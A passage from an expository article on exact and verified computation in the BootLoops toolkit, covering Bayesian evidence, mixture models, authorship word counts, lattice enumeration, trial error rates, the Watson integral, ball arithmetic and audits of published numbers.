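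### When Monte Carlo noise matters

The usual methods estimate the evidence from random samples. One could draw parameter values from the prior and average their likelihoods, which would work for the coin. It works badly for a long alignment because almost every draw of branch lengths fits the data very poorly, so the average depends on the few that fit better.

Phylogeneticists get around this by moving gradually from the prior to the data. In thermodynamic integration, a program raises the probability of the data to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At $\beta=0$ the data have no influence, and at $\beta=1$ they have their full influence. If $\langle\ln P\rangle_\beta$ is the average logarithm of the data's probability at each stage, then

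$$\ln Z=\int_0^1\langle\ln P\rangle_\beta\,d\beta.$$

The program estimates each average with a Markov chain, a random walk through the possible parameter values. Stepping-stone sampling uses the same sequence of stages but estimates a ratio for each pair of neighbouring stages. Höhna, Landis and Huelsenbeck (2021), in *Parallel power posterior analyses for fast computation of marginal likelihoods in phylogenetics*, showed how to run such stages in parallel.

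These methods handle many more species and more realistic models than BootLoops can. But they estimate the error from the same samples as the result. If the random walk never reaches an important region of parameter values, both the evidence and its stated error can be wrong, even when the usual diagnostics show no problem.

For many comparisons, the noise makes no difference. *BEAST*, a paper on another program for evolutionary trees, compares four models of the same data. Their log evidences range from about −3751 to −3655, each with an error of 0.11. The two best models beat the other two by about 95, a Bayes factor of around $10^{41}$.

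The two best models differ by only 0.80, for a Bayes factor of about 2.2. If the errors are independent, two standard errors in either direction give a range of about 1.6 to 3.0. The noise is noticeable here, but the data still hardly distinguish the two models. BootLoops could not have computed an exact fraction for this comparison, because all four models are too complicated for its exact method.

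Noise is more serious when a study combines many results. Suppose someone adds the logarithms of the evidence for 10,000 genes, each with an independent random error of 0.11. The total would have an error of about 11, enough to multiply or divide the combined Bayes factor by about 60,000. A small error in the same direction for every gene would be worse, since it would grow in proportion to the number of genes.

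An exact value is also useful for testing Monte Carlo software. A biologist can run the software on four species, compare its estimate with the fraction from JaCK & Jill, and see whether the stated error is realistic. Schwartz wrote the two companion manuscripts on phylogenetics with the biologists Scott Edwards and Paul Lewis. Lewis had helped develop stepping-stone sampling.

### One population or several

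A mixture model describes data that may come from more than one population. For example, a biologist may want to know whether the animals in a sample belong to one breeding group or two, without knowing which animal belongs where. Statisticians have long considered the evidence for such models too hard to compute exactly.

Coins again give a small example. Someone takes a coin from a bag, tosses it twice, puts it back, and then does the same again. The first pair of tosses is two heads and the second is two tails. If all the coins have the same unknown bias, the evidence is

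$$\int_0^1x^2(1-x)^2\,dx=\frac1{30}.$$

If the bag contains two kinds of coin, there are three unknowns: the share $w$ of the first kind and the two biases $x$ and $y$. With flat priors, the evidence is

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\left[wx^2+(1-w)y^2\right]\left[w(1-x)^2+(1-w)(1-y)^2\right]dw\,dx\,dy.$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, one for each way of assigning the two pairs of tosses to the two kinds of coin. The two terms that assign both pairs to the same kind contribute 1/90 each, and the other two contribute 1/54 each. The total is 8/135, and the Bayes factor in favour of two kinds is 16/9, or about 1.8.

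For 100 pairs of tosses, there are $2^{100}$ ways to assign the pairs to the two kinds of coin, or about $10^{30}$. But pairs with the same result are interchangeable, so each term depends only on how many pairs of each result are assigned to each kind of coin. If 40 pairs are two heads, 40 are two tails and 20 are mixed, the sum has only $41\times41\times21=35{,}301$ different terms. Mixalot, the BootLoops program for mixture models, evaluates the evidence as a finite sum, using a method that algebraic statisticians published in 2009. The companion manuscript by Schwartz and Subhabrata Sen, *Exact Bayesian evidence for mixture models*, covers mixtures with anywhere from two to infinitely many components.

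The saving depends on having few distinct outcomes. If every observation is different, there is nothing to group, and the number of terms again doubles with each observation.

### Shared authorship

A text with several authors is also a mixture. Scholars usually study authorship through function words, such as articles and prepositions, because writers use them at fairly steady rates whatever the subject. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) describes a classic 1963 study in which Mosteller and Wallace used counts of 70 function words to decide whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton wrote twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*.

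That method assigns each text to a single author. Schwartz instead treats every proposed division of a text among authors as a separate hypothesis and computes its evidence. Suppose one author's passages contain $n$ function words of $m$ different kinds, with counts $k_1,\dots,k_m$. If all possible sets of word rates are equally likely beforehand, the evidence for those passages is

$$\frac{(m-1)!\;k_1!\,k_2!\cdots k_m!}{(n+m-1)!},$$

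which is the coin formula when $m=2$. Multiplying the results for all the authors gives the evidence for the proposed division. The companion manuscript, *Measuring shared authorship in the Federalist Papers, Shakespeare and the Bible*, applies the mixture method to all three.

Word counts from the New Testament show how much the outcome can depend on the word and the prior. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) gives counts for two books of similar length, the Gospel of Luke (19,482 words) and Acts (18,450 words). The conjunction *te* ("and") occurs 9 times in Luke and 151 times in Acts. With a flat prior on each rate, the coin formula gives a Bayes factor of more than $10^{31}$ in favour of different rates.

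The verb form *egeneto* ("it came") occurs 69 times in Luke and 54 times in Acts. The paper also treats this difference as a challenge to common authorship, but the same formula favours a single rate by a factor of about 390. That result uses a flat prior from 0 to 100 percent, which is unreasonable for a word because it allows a book in which every second word is *egeneto*. With a flat prior from 0 to 1 percent, the factor falls to about 4.

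The very large factor for *te* shows only that the two books use the word at different rates. One author may write differently about different subjects or for different readers. The formula also overstates the evidence because it treats every word as an independent draw, although writers tend to repeat a word they have just used. A useful comparison needs texts of known authorship to show how much a single writer's rates normally vary.

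### Bursts of gene activity

Many genes produce RNA in short bursts separated by long inactive periods. Biologists try to infer how frequent and how large a gene's bursts are by counting its RNA molecules in each of several hundred cells. The data are counts, as before, but the probabilities aren't polynomials.

In a common model, the gene switches on and off at random, and the probability of finding $n$ molecules in a cell is

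$$P(n)=\frac{1}{B(a,b)}\int_0^1\frac{(\lambda p)^n e^{-\lambda p}}{n!}\,p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}\,dp.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the average number of molecules the gene would maintain if it were always on, $a$ and $b$ are the rates of switching on and off relative to the RNA decay rate, and $B(a,b)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The powers of $p$ and $1-p$ are the same as in the coin example, but because of the exponential, the result is generally not a fraction.

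The likelihood for a gene is the product of these probabilities over all the cells. Multiplying 500 accurate factors in sixteen-digit arithmetic loses little accuracy, but each factor can be hard to calculate accurately. If a program evaluates $e^{-100}$ from its power series, it adds and subtracts terms as large as $10^{42}$ that should cancel to leave about $10^{-44}$, which requires far more than sixteen digits. Good software avoids this series, but standard floating-point tools still give no bound on the final error. In *Controlled inference of transcriptional bursting from single-cell RNA counts*, Schwartz and Martin Hemberg therefore use ball arithmetic for the likelihood, which gives every value a proven error bound.

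## Listing every case, or proving that no formula exists

Questions about every possible case need either a complete list or a proof. The best-known result of an exhaustive search is the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, in which a computer checked well over a thousand map configurations.

### How to know that a list is complete

A program can list thousands of cases and still miss one. Schwartz therefore treats a list as complete only if its cases add up to a total derived from theory before the search begins, an identity that no partial list can satisfy.

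Suppose someone colours each corner of a square black or white, and counts two colourings as the same pattern if a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. There are 16 colourings, and the square has 8 symmetries. If $s$ of these symmetries leave a colouring unchanged, its pattern contains $8/s$ colourings. So if each pattern has weight $1/s$, the weights of the full list add up to $16/8=2$.

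| Pattern | Symmetries that leave it unchanged | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| No black corners | 8 | 1/8 |
| One black corner | 2 | 1/2 |
| Two black corners, side by side | 2 | 1/2 |
| Two black corners, opposite | 4 | 1/4 |
| Three black corners | 2 | 1/2 |
| Four black corners | 8 | 1/8 |

Without the opposite corners, the total would be only 1¾. Every weight is positive, so leaving out a pattern always lowers the total. But listing "one black corner" twice would exactly make up for leaving out "two black corners, side by side", so the program must also check that no two entries are the same pattern.

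Siegel's mass formula, published in 1935, provides such a total for lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of stacked cubes, in any number of dimensions. It is even and unimodular if it has one point per unit of volume and the squared distance between any two points is an even whole number. Such lattices exist only in dimensions divisible by eight. In dimension $n$, their weights add up to

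$$\sum_L\frac{1}{|\mathrm{Aut}(L)|}=\frac{|B_{n/2}|}{n}\prod_{j=1}^{n/2-1}\frac{|B_{2j}|}{4j},$$

where $|\mathrm{Aut}(L)|$ is the number of rotations and reflections about a lattice point that leave the lattice $L$ unchanged. The $B_k$ are the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence of fractions that includes $B_2=1/6$, $B_4=-1/30$ and $B_6=1/42$. For dimension eight, the right-hand side is

$$\frac1{240}\times\frac1{24}\times\frac1{240}\times\frac1{504}=\frac1{696{,}729{,}600}.$$

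One lattice of this kind is E8. Each of its points has eight coordinates that add up to an even number and are either all whole numbers or all halfway between whole numbers. The origin has 240 nearest neighbours. Symmetries of the lattice can move any of these to any other, and 2,903,040 symmetries leave a given one in place. E8 therefore has $240\times2{,}903{,}040=696{,}729{,}600$ symmetries, and its weight alone equals the required total. A second lattice would push the sum above that total, so E8 is the only lattice of this kind.

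In dimension 16, two copies of E8 form a lattice that accounts for about 41 percent of the total, so someone who had found only this lattice would know that the list was incomplete. The only other lattice supplies the remaining 59 percent. In dimension 32, the total is more than 40 million. Every lattice has at least two symmetries, so the formula shows, without listing any lattices, that there must be more than 80 million of them.

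If a different algorithm for the same search exists, Schwartz also requires the two lists to match.

### Flux vacua in string theory

String theory needs more dimensions of space than the three we see. In a common version, the other six are curled up in a tiny Calabi–Yau manifold. The size and shape of this manifold can vary in many independent ways, called moduli, and each modulus would produce a massless particle that nobody has observed. *TASI Lectures on de Sitter Vacua* (McAllister and Schachner, 2025) introduces this problem and the usual remedy, which is to add fluxes. Fluxes are similar to magnetic fields, run through the holes in the manifold, and can give the moduli a mass. A flux vacuum is a stable state of the theory with a particular choice of fluxes.

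The flux through each hole must be a whole number of units, so the possible choices form a lattice. The fluxes also carry a charge, and the theory limits the total charge, which keeps the numbers from becoming too large. There are still far too many possibilities to list. *The tadpole conjecture at large complex-structure* (Plauschinn, 2021) quotes estimates from $10^{500}$ to $10^{272{,}000}$ for the whole of string theory. A complete list is realistic only for a restricted problem, such as a single manifold with few moduli.

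Physicists have mostly estimated the number of vacua. In *Counting Flux Vacua* (2003), Ashok and Douglas derived a formula that becomes exact as the number of fluxes grows. It counts some vacua as positive and others as negative, so they can partly cancel. *Flux vacua* (2019) calculated geometric factors for several simple models and found that these factors could change such estimates considerably. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't show whether any of the vacua gives a mass to every modulus; that requires looking at all of them.

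Terrier, a BootLoops program, lists the fluxes in exact arithmetic, and Siegel's mass formula gives the total to check the list against. As a simplified example, suppose the possible fluxes were the points of the E8 lattice, and the charge limit allowed a squared distance of at most 4 from the origin. A theorem about E8 gives the number of points at squared distance $2n$ as 240 times the sum of the cubes of $n$'s divisors, so there are 240 points at squared distance 2 and $240\times(1+8)=2{,}160$ at squared distance 4. That makes 2,400 points besides the origin, so a program that found 2,399 would have missed one.

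With a complete list of fluxes, the theorist still has to work out which ones give a stable vacuum, and an error in that step could affect every entry. The companion manuscript on this work is *Exact methods for string flux vacua*.

### Bugs that skip cases

A small example shows how a bug can make an exhaustive search skip cases. Suppose the question is whether any number below 2,000 is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. Since $12^3=1{,}728$ and $13^3=2{,}197$, it is enough to try whole numbers from 1 to 12. In Python, a programmer might write this range as `range(1, 12)`, which stops at 11. The program then runs without an error and reports that there is no such number, although

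$$1{,}729=1^3+12^3=9^3+10^3.$$

A planted control can expose the bug. The user could tell the program to report 1,853, which is $5^3+12^3$, as if it were a solution. The faulty program never tries 12, so it misses the planted number. It would have found $468=5^3+7^3$, so a case planted in the middle of the range would have made the program look correct. It is best to plant cases at the edges of the search as well, and in any part that the program handles separately.

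A completeness identity would also catch this mistake, because there are 78 ways to choose two numbers from 1 to 12 with repeats allowed and the program tries only 66. Planted controls matter more in the many searches that have no such identity.

### Exact error rates for clinical trials

Before a drug trial starts, its designers need to know how often its rules would lead to a wrong conclusion. The type I error rate is the probability of concluding that a useless drug works, and the power is the probability of detecting a drug that does work. In an adaptive trial, researchers check the results partway through and may stop early or change the plan, which makes both probabilities harder to calculate. Designers usually estimate them by simulating a few thousand trials.

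For a small trial, one can count the outcomes. Suppose half of all patients recover on the standard treatment. Researchers give a new drug to ten patients and check the results after five and after ten. They start with a flat prior on the drug's recovery rate, and declare the drug effective if the probability that this rate exceeds 50 percent is above 95 percent. At the first check, all five patients must have recovered (98.4 percent), because four recoveries give a probability of only 89.1 percent. At the second, eight recoveries are enough (96.7 percent) but seven are not (88.7 percent).

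If the drug is no better than the standard treatment, all $2^{10}=1{,}024$ sequences of outcomes are equally likely. Of these, 56 contain at least eight recoveries. Another 16 start with five recoveries but would have ended with fewer than eight, so the drug passes only because of the early look. The type I error rate is therefore 72/1,024, or 7.0 percent, compared with 5.5 percent without the early look. If the drug cures 80 percent of patients, the power is 69.7 percent with the early look and 67.8 percent without it.

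With 5,000 simulated trials, the estimated error rate would typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points. That is accurate enough to compare designs roughly, but not to decide whether one meets a strict limit. A design with a true error rate of 5.2 percent could easily get an estimate below 5 percent.

*Operating characteristics for binary outcome example*, a supplementary table on Bayesian trials of about 1,300 patients, shows how early looks affect a trial of realistic size. The type I error rate rises from 2.04 percent with no early look to 2.91 percent with five. The table also seems to contain some simulation noise, because the reported power falls from 90.01 percent with one look, after 667 patients, to 89.61 percent with looks after 334, 667 and 1,001. If both designs used the same threshold for success, the true power can't have fallen, because the extra looks only add chances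 to declare success.

Counting sequences one by one soon becomes impossible, because a trial with forty patients has more than a trillion of them. But the rules in the example depend only on how many patients have had the drug and how many have recovered, and a forty-patient trial has only 861 combinations of those two numbers. A program can go through the trial patient by patient and add up the probabilities of all the ways to reach each combination. This method is called dynamic programming, and BootLoops also uses it to find the best cut points for Medicare's star ratings.

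For rules that involve integrals without a simple exact value, Schwartz calculates a range that provably contains the answer. Trials with several drugs need more counts, which makes the calculation larger. The calculated error rate also depends on the design's assumptions, so it may be wrong, however many digits it has, if patients drop out or if recovery becomes more common during the trial for some other reason. The companion manuscript *Exact versus simulated operating characteristics of published adaptive and Bayesian trial designs* applies the exact method to trial designs from the literature.

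### Ruling out readings of the Voynich manuscript

The Voynich manuscript is a fifteenth-century book in a script that nobody can read. The text may be in an unknown language, in cipher, or meaningless. There is no complete list of possible readings and no identity like the mass formula, so any study that excludes a reading has some chance of being wrong.

Schwartz writes each reading as a model that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of symbols. A program fits the model to some of the pages and tests how well it predicts the others. The withheld pages serve the same purpose as held-out points, since someone with enough freedom to choose the language and spelling can make almost any reading fit the pages used to develop it.

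A failure on the withheld pages counts against a reading only if the test can recognise real text encrypted in a similar way. Suppose the reading is that the book contains Latin in a certain type of cipher. A model could encrypt a hundred Latin texts of the same length in that way and run the test on each. If the test recognised 95 of them, a genuine Latin cipher would fail only 5 percent of the time. Assuming that a false reading always fails, a failure on the withheld pages should then lower the reading's probability from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If the test recognised only 30 of the texts, the same failure would lower the probability only to 41 percent.

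Schneier on Security's *Substitution Cipher Based on The Voynich Manuscript* describes the Naibbe cipher, which can supply suitable disguised texts. It turns Latin or Italian into text that shares many of the manuscript's statistical properties. A person can use it by hand with fifteenth-century materials, and the original text can be recovered. The cipher weakens any argument that the manuscript must be meaningless because its statistics are so unlike those of ordinary languages, though it doesn't show that the manuscript is in code. Its output would also be difficult for Schwartz's kind of test to detect.

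The rival view also has recent defenders. In *Not Deciphering The Voynich Manuscript*, the blogger rba (2026) argues that the book is a meaningless fabrication, "an elaborate, extended medieval doodle", but concedes that the evidence falls short of the modern standard for proving fraud. In *How the Voynich Manuscript was created*, Timm (2014) concluded from groups of similarly spelled words that the scribe had used a method for generating text. Such a method can also be written as a probability model and tested on withheld pages. If it predicted those pages as well as a model of a language did, the test couldn't be used to choose between them.

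In October 2026, Lee reported new evidence in the journal *Digital Medievalist* that someone bound the pages in the wrong order, and said that research based on the present order needs revisiting (*No Wonder We Can't Read the Voynich Manuscript*). This would have little effect on a model that treats each page separately, but a model in which the scribe altered words from the previous page would be comparing the wrong pages. Schwartz's companion manuscript, *How the Voynich Manuscript was written*, came out three weeks before Lee's article.

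### The Watson integral

Consider a random walk on a cubic lattice, in which a walker moves one unit at each step, forwards or backwards along one of three axes. If the walker chooses the axes with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, what is the chance of ever returning to the starting point? The answer depends on the Watson integral,

$$W(w)=\frac1{\pi^3}\int_{[0,\pi]^3}\frac{dx\,dy\,dz}{w-(a\cos x+b\cos y+c\cos z)}.$$

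Expanding the fraction in powers of $1/w$ gives

$$W(w)=\sum_{n=0}^\infty\frac{p_n}{w^{n+1}},$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that the walker is back at the start after $n$ steps. For example, $p_2=(a^2+b^2+c^2)/2$, because the walker has to undo the first step. At $w=1$, the sum is the average number of visits to the starting point, including the beginning of the walk, and the chance of returning is $1-1/W(1)$.

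In 1939, the mathematician G. N. Watson found a formula for the case where all three axes are equally likely. As MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, shows, he first turned the triple integral into a double one. His result was

$$W(1)=\frac{12}{\pi^2}\left(18+12\sqrt2-10\sqrt3-7\sqrt6\right)K(k)^2,\qquad k=(2-\sqrt3)(\sqrt3-\sqrt2),$$

where $K$ is the complete elliptic integral

$$K(k)=\int_0^{\pi/2}\frac{d\phi}{\sqrt{1-k^2\sin^2\phi}}.$$

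The value is about 1.516, so the walker returns with a probability of about 34 percent. Later researchers found formulas for cases where two of the three probabilities are equal, each containing a product of two complete elliptic integrals. Nobody knew whether a similar formula existed when all three differ.

### Finding the integral's differential equation

The proof that no such formula exists starts from a differential equation for $W$. Creative telescoping, the method Schwartz uses to prove this equation, is easier to follow for a walk along a single line. The corresponding integral is

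$$W_1(w)=\frac1\pi\int_0^\pi\frac{d\theta}{w-\cos\theta}.$$

The method looks for a combination of the integrand and its derivatives with respect to $w$ that equals the derivative of something else with respect to $\theta$. Here it finds

$$(w^2-1)\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\!\left(\frac1{w-\cos\theta}\right)+\frac{w}{w-\cos\theta}=-\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\!\left(\frac{\sin\theta}{w-\cos\theta}\right).$$

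Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to $\pi$ gives zero, because $\sin\theta$ is zero at both ends. The left-hand side therefore gives $(w^2-1)W_1'+wW_1=0$. The solution with the correct behaviour at large $w$ is $W_1=1/\sqrt{w^2-1}$, a closed form.

For the cubic lattice, Annihilator first calculated many of the coefficients $p_n$ exactly and searched for an equation that fitted them. It found one of order five, meaning its highest derivative is the fifth. Because a fit to finitely many coefficients isn't a proof, Annihilator then proved the equation by creative telescoping. It also proved that $W$ satisfies no equation of lower order.

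### Why a product of elliptic integrals cannot work

A complete elliptic integral satisfies an equation of order two. If $f$ and $g$ are two such functions, the equations express $f''$ in terms of $f$ and $f'$, and $g''$ in terms of $g$ and $g'$. Every derivative of the product $fg$ is therefore a combination of just four quantities:

$$fg,\quad f'g,\quad fg',\quad f'g'.$$

The product and its first four derivatives are five combinations of these four quantities, so they can't all be independent. The relation between them is a differential equation of order at most four. Multiplying $fg$ by an algebraic factor, such as a square root of a polynomial, doesn't change this count, so a function whose simplest equation has order five can't equal such a product.

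There is one loophole, because $k$ may contain square roots that depend on $w$ in the known formulas. A differential equation of order five can sometimes split into equations of lower order if the coefficients may also contain such roots. Schwartz rules this out with the equation's differential Galois group, which describes how its solutions can mix while preserving all the algebraic relations between them. For general values of $a$, $b$ and $c$, this group is SO(5), the group of rotations in five dimensions. An equation with this group doesn't split even if the coefficients may contain algebraic roots, and its solutions can't be built from those of second-order equations.

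The integral is associated with a K3 surface, but that alone would not have ruled out a formula that is a product of elliptic integrals. *Special Functions and Geometries in Scattering Amplitudes* (2025) explains why the three-loop banana integral has such a formula even though it also involves a K3 surface. The banana integral's differential equation is third-order and comes from squaring the solutions of a second-order equation. When $f$ and $g$ satisfy the same equation, their products can reduce to combinations of $f^2$, $ff'$ and $(f')^2$, which leaves three quantities instead of four.

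The order-five case also arises in cosmology. *Elliptic master integrals and the one-loop cosmological wavefunction* (2026) found a K3 surface with an equation of order five in a calculation where the momenta form a regular tetrahedron. The equation's solutions aren't simply products of elliptic integrals either, and they obey a quadratic relation typical of K3 surfaces. For general momenta, the order rises to eight.

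The theorem excludes any formula for the general Watson integral that is a product of two complete elliptic integrals and an algebraic factor. It also excludes the hypergeometric function ${}_3F_2$, another common candidate, whose equation has order three. Formulas built from functions with higher-order equations remain possible, as do formulas for special values of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Schwartz reports one specially constructed case in which the integral reduces to values of the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, at multiples of 1/16. For any other choice of probabilities, a program can still use the differential equation to calculate the chance of return to as many digits as needed.

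### Checking the proof without the model

A person can confirm the equation for the one-dimensional walk with a few lines of calculus. The cubic lattice needs a longer identity, with derivatives in $x$, $y$ and $z$, but it can be checked the same way, by differentiating both sides, subtracting, and seeing whether the result is zero. A computer algebra system can do this without a language model. It should also confirm that the terms at the ends of the integration range cancel.

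Such identities can be far too long to check by hand. *Diagonals of rational functions* (2020) used creative telescoping on a range of problems, and one of the operators it obtained has order eleven and takes 48,990 characters to write down. Routine algebra is enough to check an operator of this size, even when finding it takes a long search.

Differentiation confirms only that $W$ satisfies the equation of order five. The theorem also depends on the proof that no equation of lower order exists and on the calculation of the Galois group. To check these without relying on Claude's code, a mathematician could use an established computer algebra system to look for factors of the equation. If the system found a factor, the argument against elliptic integrals would have to be re-examined, though the differential equation would still be correct. When Schwartz released BootLoops, he was still preparing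 the full account, *The anisotropic Watson integral*, with the mathematician Noam Elkies and the physicist Thomas Grimm.

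## Bounding rounding error and auditing published numbers

A computer can handle the fractions in a phylogenetic evidence calculation or a trial's error rate without rounding. Most scientific calculations also contain square roots, logarithms or exponentials, whose decimals never end, so the computer has to round them. BootLoops uses ball arithmetic to keep a proven bound on the resulting error, both in new calculations and in checks of published numbers.

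### Ball arithmetic

A ball is a number stored as a midpoint $m$ and a radius $r$, written $m\pm r$, with a guarantee that the true value lies between $m-r$ and $m+r$. FLINT's *Feature overview*, a documentation page for an open-source mathematics library, describes ball arithmetic as floating-point arithmetic with an error bound attached to each variable. Programmers can work out such bounds by hand, but this is slow and error-prone. Traditional interval arithmetic stores both ends of the range at full precision, which doubles the computing resources needed. A ball needs full precision only for its midpoint.

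Every operation on balls must return a ball that contains all the possible results. For addition and multiplication, the rules are

$$(m_1\pm r_1)+(m_2\pm r_2)=(m_1+m_2)\pm(r_1+r_2),$$

$$(m_1\pm r_1)(m_2\pm r_2)=m_1m_2\pm\left(|m_1|r_2+|m_2|r_1+r_1r_2\right).$$

For example, $(2\pm0.1)(3\pm0.1)=6\pm0.51$. The possible products run from 5.51 to 6.51, which all lie inside the ball. When the program rounds the new midpoint, it adds the rounding error to the radius, and it always rounds the radius up. If a calculation divides by a ball that contains zero, the result could be arbitrarily large, so the radius becomes infinite.

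Muller's recurrence, the sequence from the first section that should converge to 6, shows what the radius adds. Schwartz computed its hundredth term at three working precisions, with and without ball arithmetic.

| Working precision | Ordinary arithmetic | Ball arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 16 digits | 100 | Infinite radius, no digit guaranteed |
| 50 digits | 100 | Infinite radius, no digit guaranteed |
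| 300 digits | 6.0000000160995649 | 6.0000000160995649 ± 3 × 10⁻¹⁴⁶ |

Over a hundred steps, the seventeenfold growth described earlier multiplies the rounding error by roughly $10^{122}$, so ordinary arithmetic needs more than about 120 digits to get the hundredth term right. Using 300 digits would give the correct value, but nothing in the output would distinguish it from the wrong value at fifty digits. Balls let the user see the precision running out. At fifty digits, the radius of the thirtieth term is already $3\times10^{-6}$, while the value is still close to 6.

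The user tells Baller, the toolkit's program for ball arithmetic, how many correct digits they need, and Baller raises the working precision until it can guarantee them. For sixteen digits of the hundredth term, it raises the working precision from 30 to 240 digits before it certifies 6.0000000160995649. If it can't guarantee the digits, it returns no number and reports which test failed.

This is safer than the usual precaution of computing with a few extra digits, because a single subtraction of two nearly equal numbers can destroy thirty digits. Repeating the whole calculation at higher precision is another common check, but it can be impractical when there are millions of operations. As with a mistyped integral, if a user typed 113 instead of 111 in Muller's recurrence, Baller would certify the digits of the wrong sequence.

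### When the bounds become too wide

The radius in ball arithmetic always allows for the worst-case error. In the 300-digit calculation above, the growth of the radius used up about 154 digits, although the actual error growth accounts for only about 122. This overestimate is harmless there, but in statistics it can make the answer useless.

The trouble starts when the same unknown appears more than once. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is $x=0.5\pm0.1$. The probability of a head followed by a tail is $x(1-x)$, which ball arithmetic evaluates as

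$$(0.5\pm0.1)(0.5\pm0.1)=0.25\pm0.11.$$

The true value always lies between 0.24 and 0.25. If $x$ is a little too high, $1-x$ is too low by the same amount, and the two errors nearly cancel. The multiplication rule treats the two factors as unrelated, so it does not account for the cancellation.

With more tosses, the excess grows exponentially. For 100 heads and 100 tails and a much narrower range, $x=0.5\pm0.01$, each of the 200 factors has a radius of 2 percent. Multiplying them gives a ball whose radius is about 51 times its midpoint, so it includes negative probabilities. The true probability of the sequence varies by only 4 percent over that range.

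Schwartz and Claude encountered this problem in a likelihood for linguistic data, a product of hundreds of factors that all depended on one parameter. Ball arithmetic returned a range of width $10^{22}$, although the likelihood's true sensitivity to the parameter was only a few hundred. The range contained the answer but was too wide to be useful.

They solved it with a centred Taylor form, a standard device in numerical analysis. Instead of a range for each factor, the program keeps a short power series in $h$, the distance of the parameter from the middle of its range. For the coin, $x=\tfrac12+h$, and

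$$x(1-x)=\left(\tfrac12+h\right)\left(\tfrac12-h\right)=\tfrac14+\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\right)h-h^2.$$

The terms in $h$ cancel before the program substitutes a range for $h$. With $h$ between −0.1 and 0.1, the remaining expression gives exactly the range 0.24 to 0.25. For more complicated factors the series is infinite, so the program cuts it off at a chosen power and adds a proven bound on the omitted terms.

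The BootLoops routine for this is ERAS, short for "exact remainder-aware series". It comes with test problems whose known answers any adapted version must reproduce. Schwartz has since used it for mixture models and population genetics. ERAS works best when the parameter's range is narrow. Over a wide range, the bound on the omitted terms can become large, and the usual remedy is to divide the range into smaller pieces.

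### Different or equal

If the balls containing two numbers don't overlap, the numbers are different. If the balls do overlap, the numbers may be equal or may differ slightly. If the balls still overlap when their radii are smaller, that only lowers the limit on how much the numbers could differ.

For example, $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$, the near miss from the section on testing closed forms, is about $7.5\times10^{-13}$ below the whole number 262537412640768744. A ball of radius $10^{-10}$ around $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ contains the whole number, so the comparison is inconclusive. A ball of radius $10^{-13}$ excludes it, which proves that the two numbers are different. If they were equal, the comparison would be inconclusive at any radius above zero.

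A user who needs to prove an equality therefore needs another method. In BootLoops, this is usually exact arithmetic with fractions, as for the tied evolutionary trees, or a separately proved identity. When theory already guarantees that the answer is a whole number, a ball that contains only one whole number is enough to identify it.

Balls can also prove that an equation has a solution, even if nobody knows the solution exactly. The Krawczyk test does this by applying a version of Newton's method to a whole interval at once. For an equation $f(x)=0$ and an interval $X$ with midpoint $m$, it calculates

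$$K(X)=m-Y f(m)+\left(1-Y f'(X)\right)(X-m),$$

where $f'(X)$ is a range for the slope over the interval and $Y$ is a number close to 1 divided by the slope. If $K(X)$ lies entirely inside $X$, the interval contains exactly one solution.

Take $f(x)=x^2-2$ and $X=1.4\pm0.1$. The slope on $X$ lies between 2.6 and 3, so $Y=1/2.8$ is a reasonable choice, and $K(X)$ is about $1.4143\pm0.0072$. This is well inside $X$, so there is exactly one square root of 2 between 1.3 and 1.5. A bad choice of $Y$ can make the test fail but can't lead to a false conclusion. With several unknowns, $X$ becomes a box and $Y$ a matrix.

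Schwartz applies the test to the equilibria of a simple model, written with David Johnston, of oxygen in the Earth's early atmosphere. The test can also show that a candidate string vacuum, found only approximately by a computer, really exists.

### How an audit works

An audit in BootLoops recalculates a published number from the publication's own inputs. The auditor follows the stated rule one step at a time and compares the result with the printed value. A program called Recount does the arithmetic in exact fractions, so the auditor's rounding can't cause a disagreement.

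Schwartz allows four verdicts. The table gives a simple example of each.

| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| The published inputs reproduce the number | A report says that 3 of 4 patients recovered, or 75 percent |
| The number follows only under an unstated convention | A report says that 5 of 8 patients recovered, or 62 percent |
| The published information leaves the number undetermined | A report gives an average recovery time, but only the shortest and longest individual times |
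| Nobody can examine the number | A report gives an average without any data or method |

In the second row, the exact figure is 62.5 percent. Many people would round this to 63, but Python's standard rounding function rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, which gives 62. The report may have used that convention without mentioning it, so the auditor can't call the published figure wrong.

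When the recalculation disagrees with the published value, Schwartz reports the criterion he applied, the step where the discrepancy arises and its size. A reader can then repeat the comparison from the same inputs, which matters because the audit itself may be wrong. Exact arithmetic rules out rounding error, but the auditor may have misread the rule or used the wrong version of the data.

The same approach can test scientific software. Population geneticists use programs such as polyDFE, dadi and fastDFE to infer how harmful or helpful mutations are from how often each variant occurs in a sample. These programs use floating-point arithmetic, which can fail when selection is strong and the sample is large. BootLoops can calculate the expected frequencies as exact fractions, and comparing each program's output with them shows where it stops being reliable.

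### Medicare star ratings

Medicare's star ratings depend on cut points, the scores at which one rating ends and the next begins. Schwartz judges a set of cut points by its squared error, the sum of the squared distances between each score and the average score in its rating bin. The best cut points have the smallest squared error.

Suppose six hospitals have scores of 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 12, and the rating has three bins. The best split is {1, 2, 4}, {7, 8}, {12}, with a squared error of 5.17. K-means, a common method for this task, doesn't always find it. It starts with a guess for the centre of each bin, assigns every score to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its scores, and repeats until nothing changes.

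If the starting guesses are 1, 8 and 12, k-means finds the best split. If they are 1, 6 and 12, it puts the score of 4 in the middle bin and gets {1, 2}, {4, 7, 8}, {12}. The new centres are 1.5, 6.33 and 12. The score of 4 is slightly closer to 6.33 than to 1.5, so it stays there and the program stops, with a squared error of 9.17. The hospital that scored 4 gets a better rating than it would under the best split, only because of the starting guesses.

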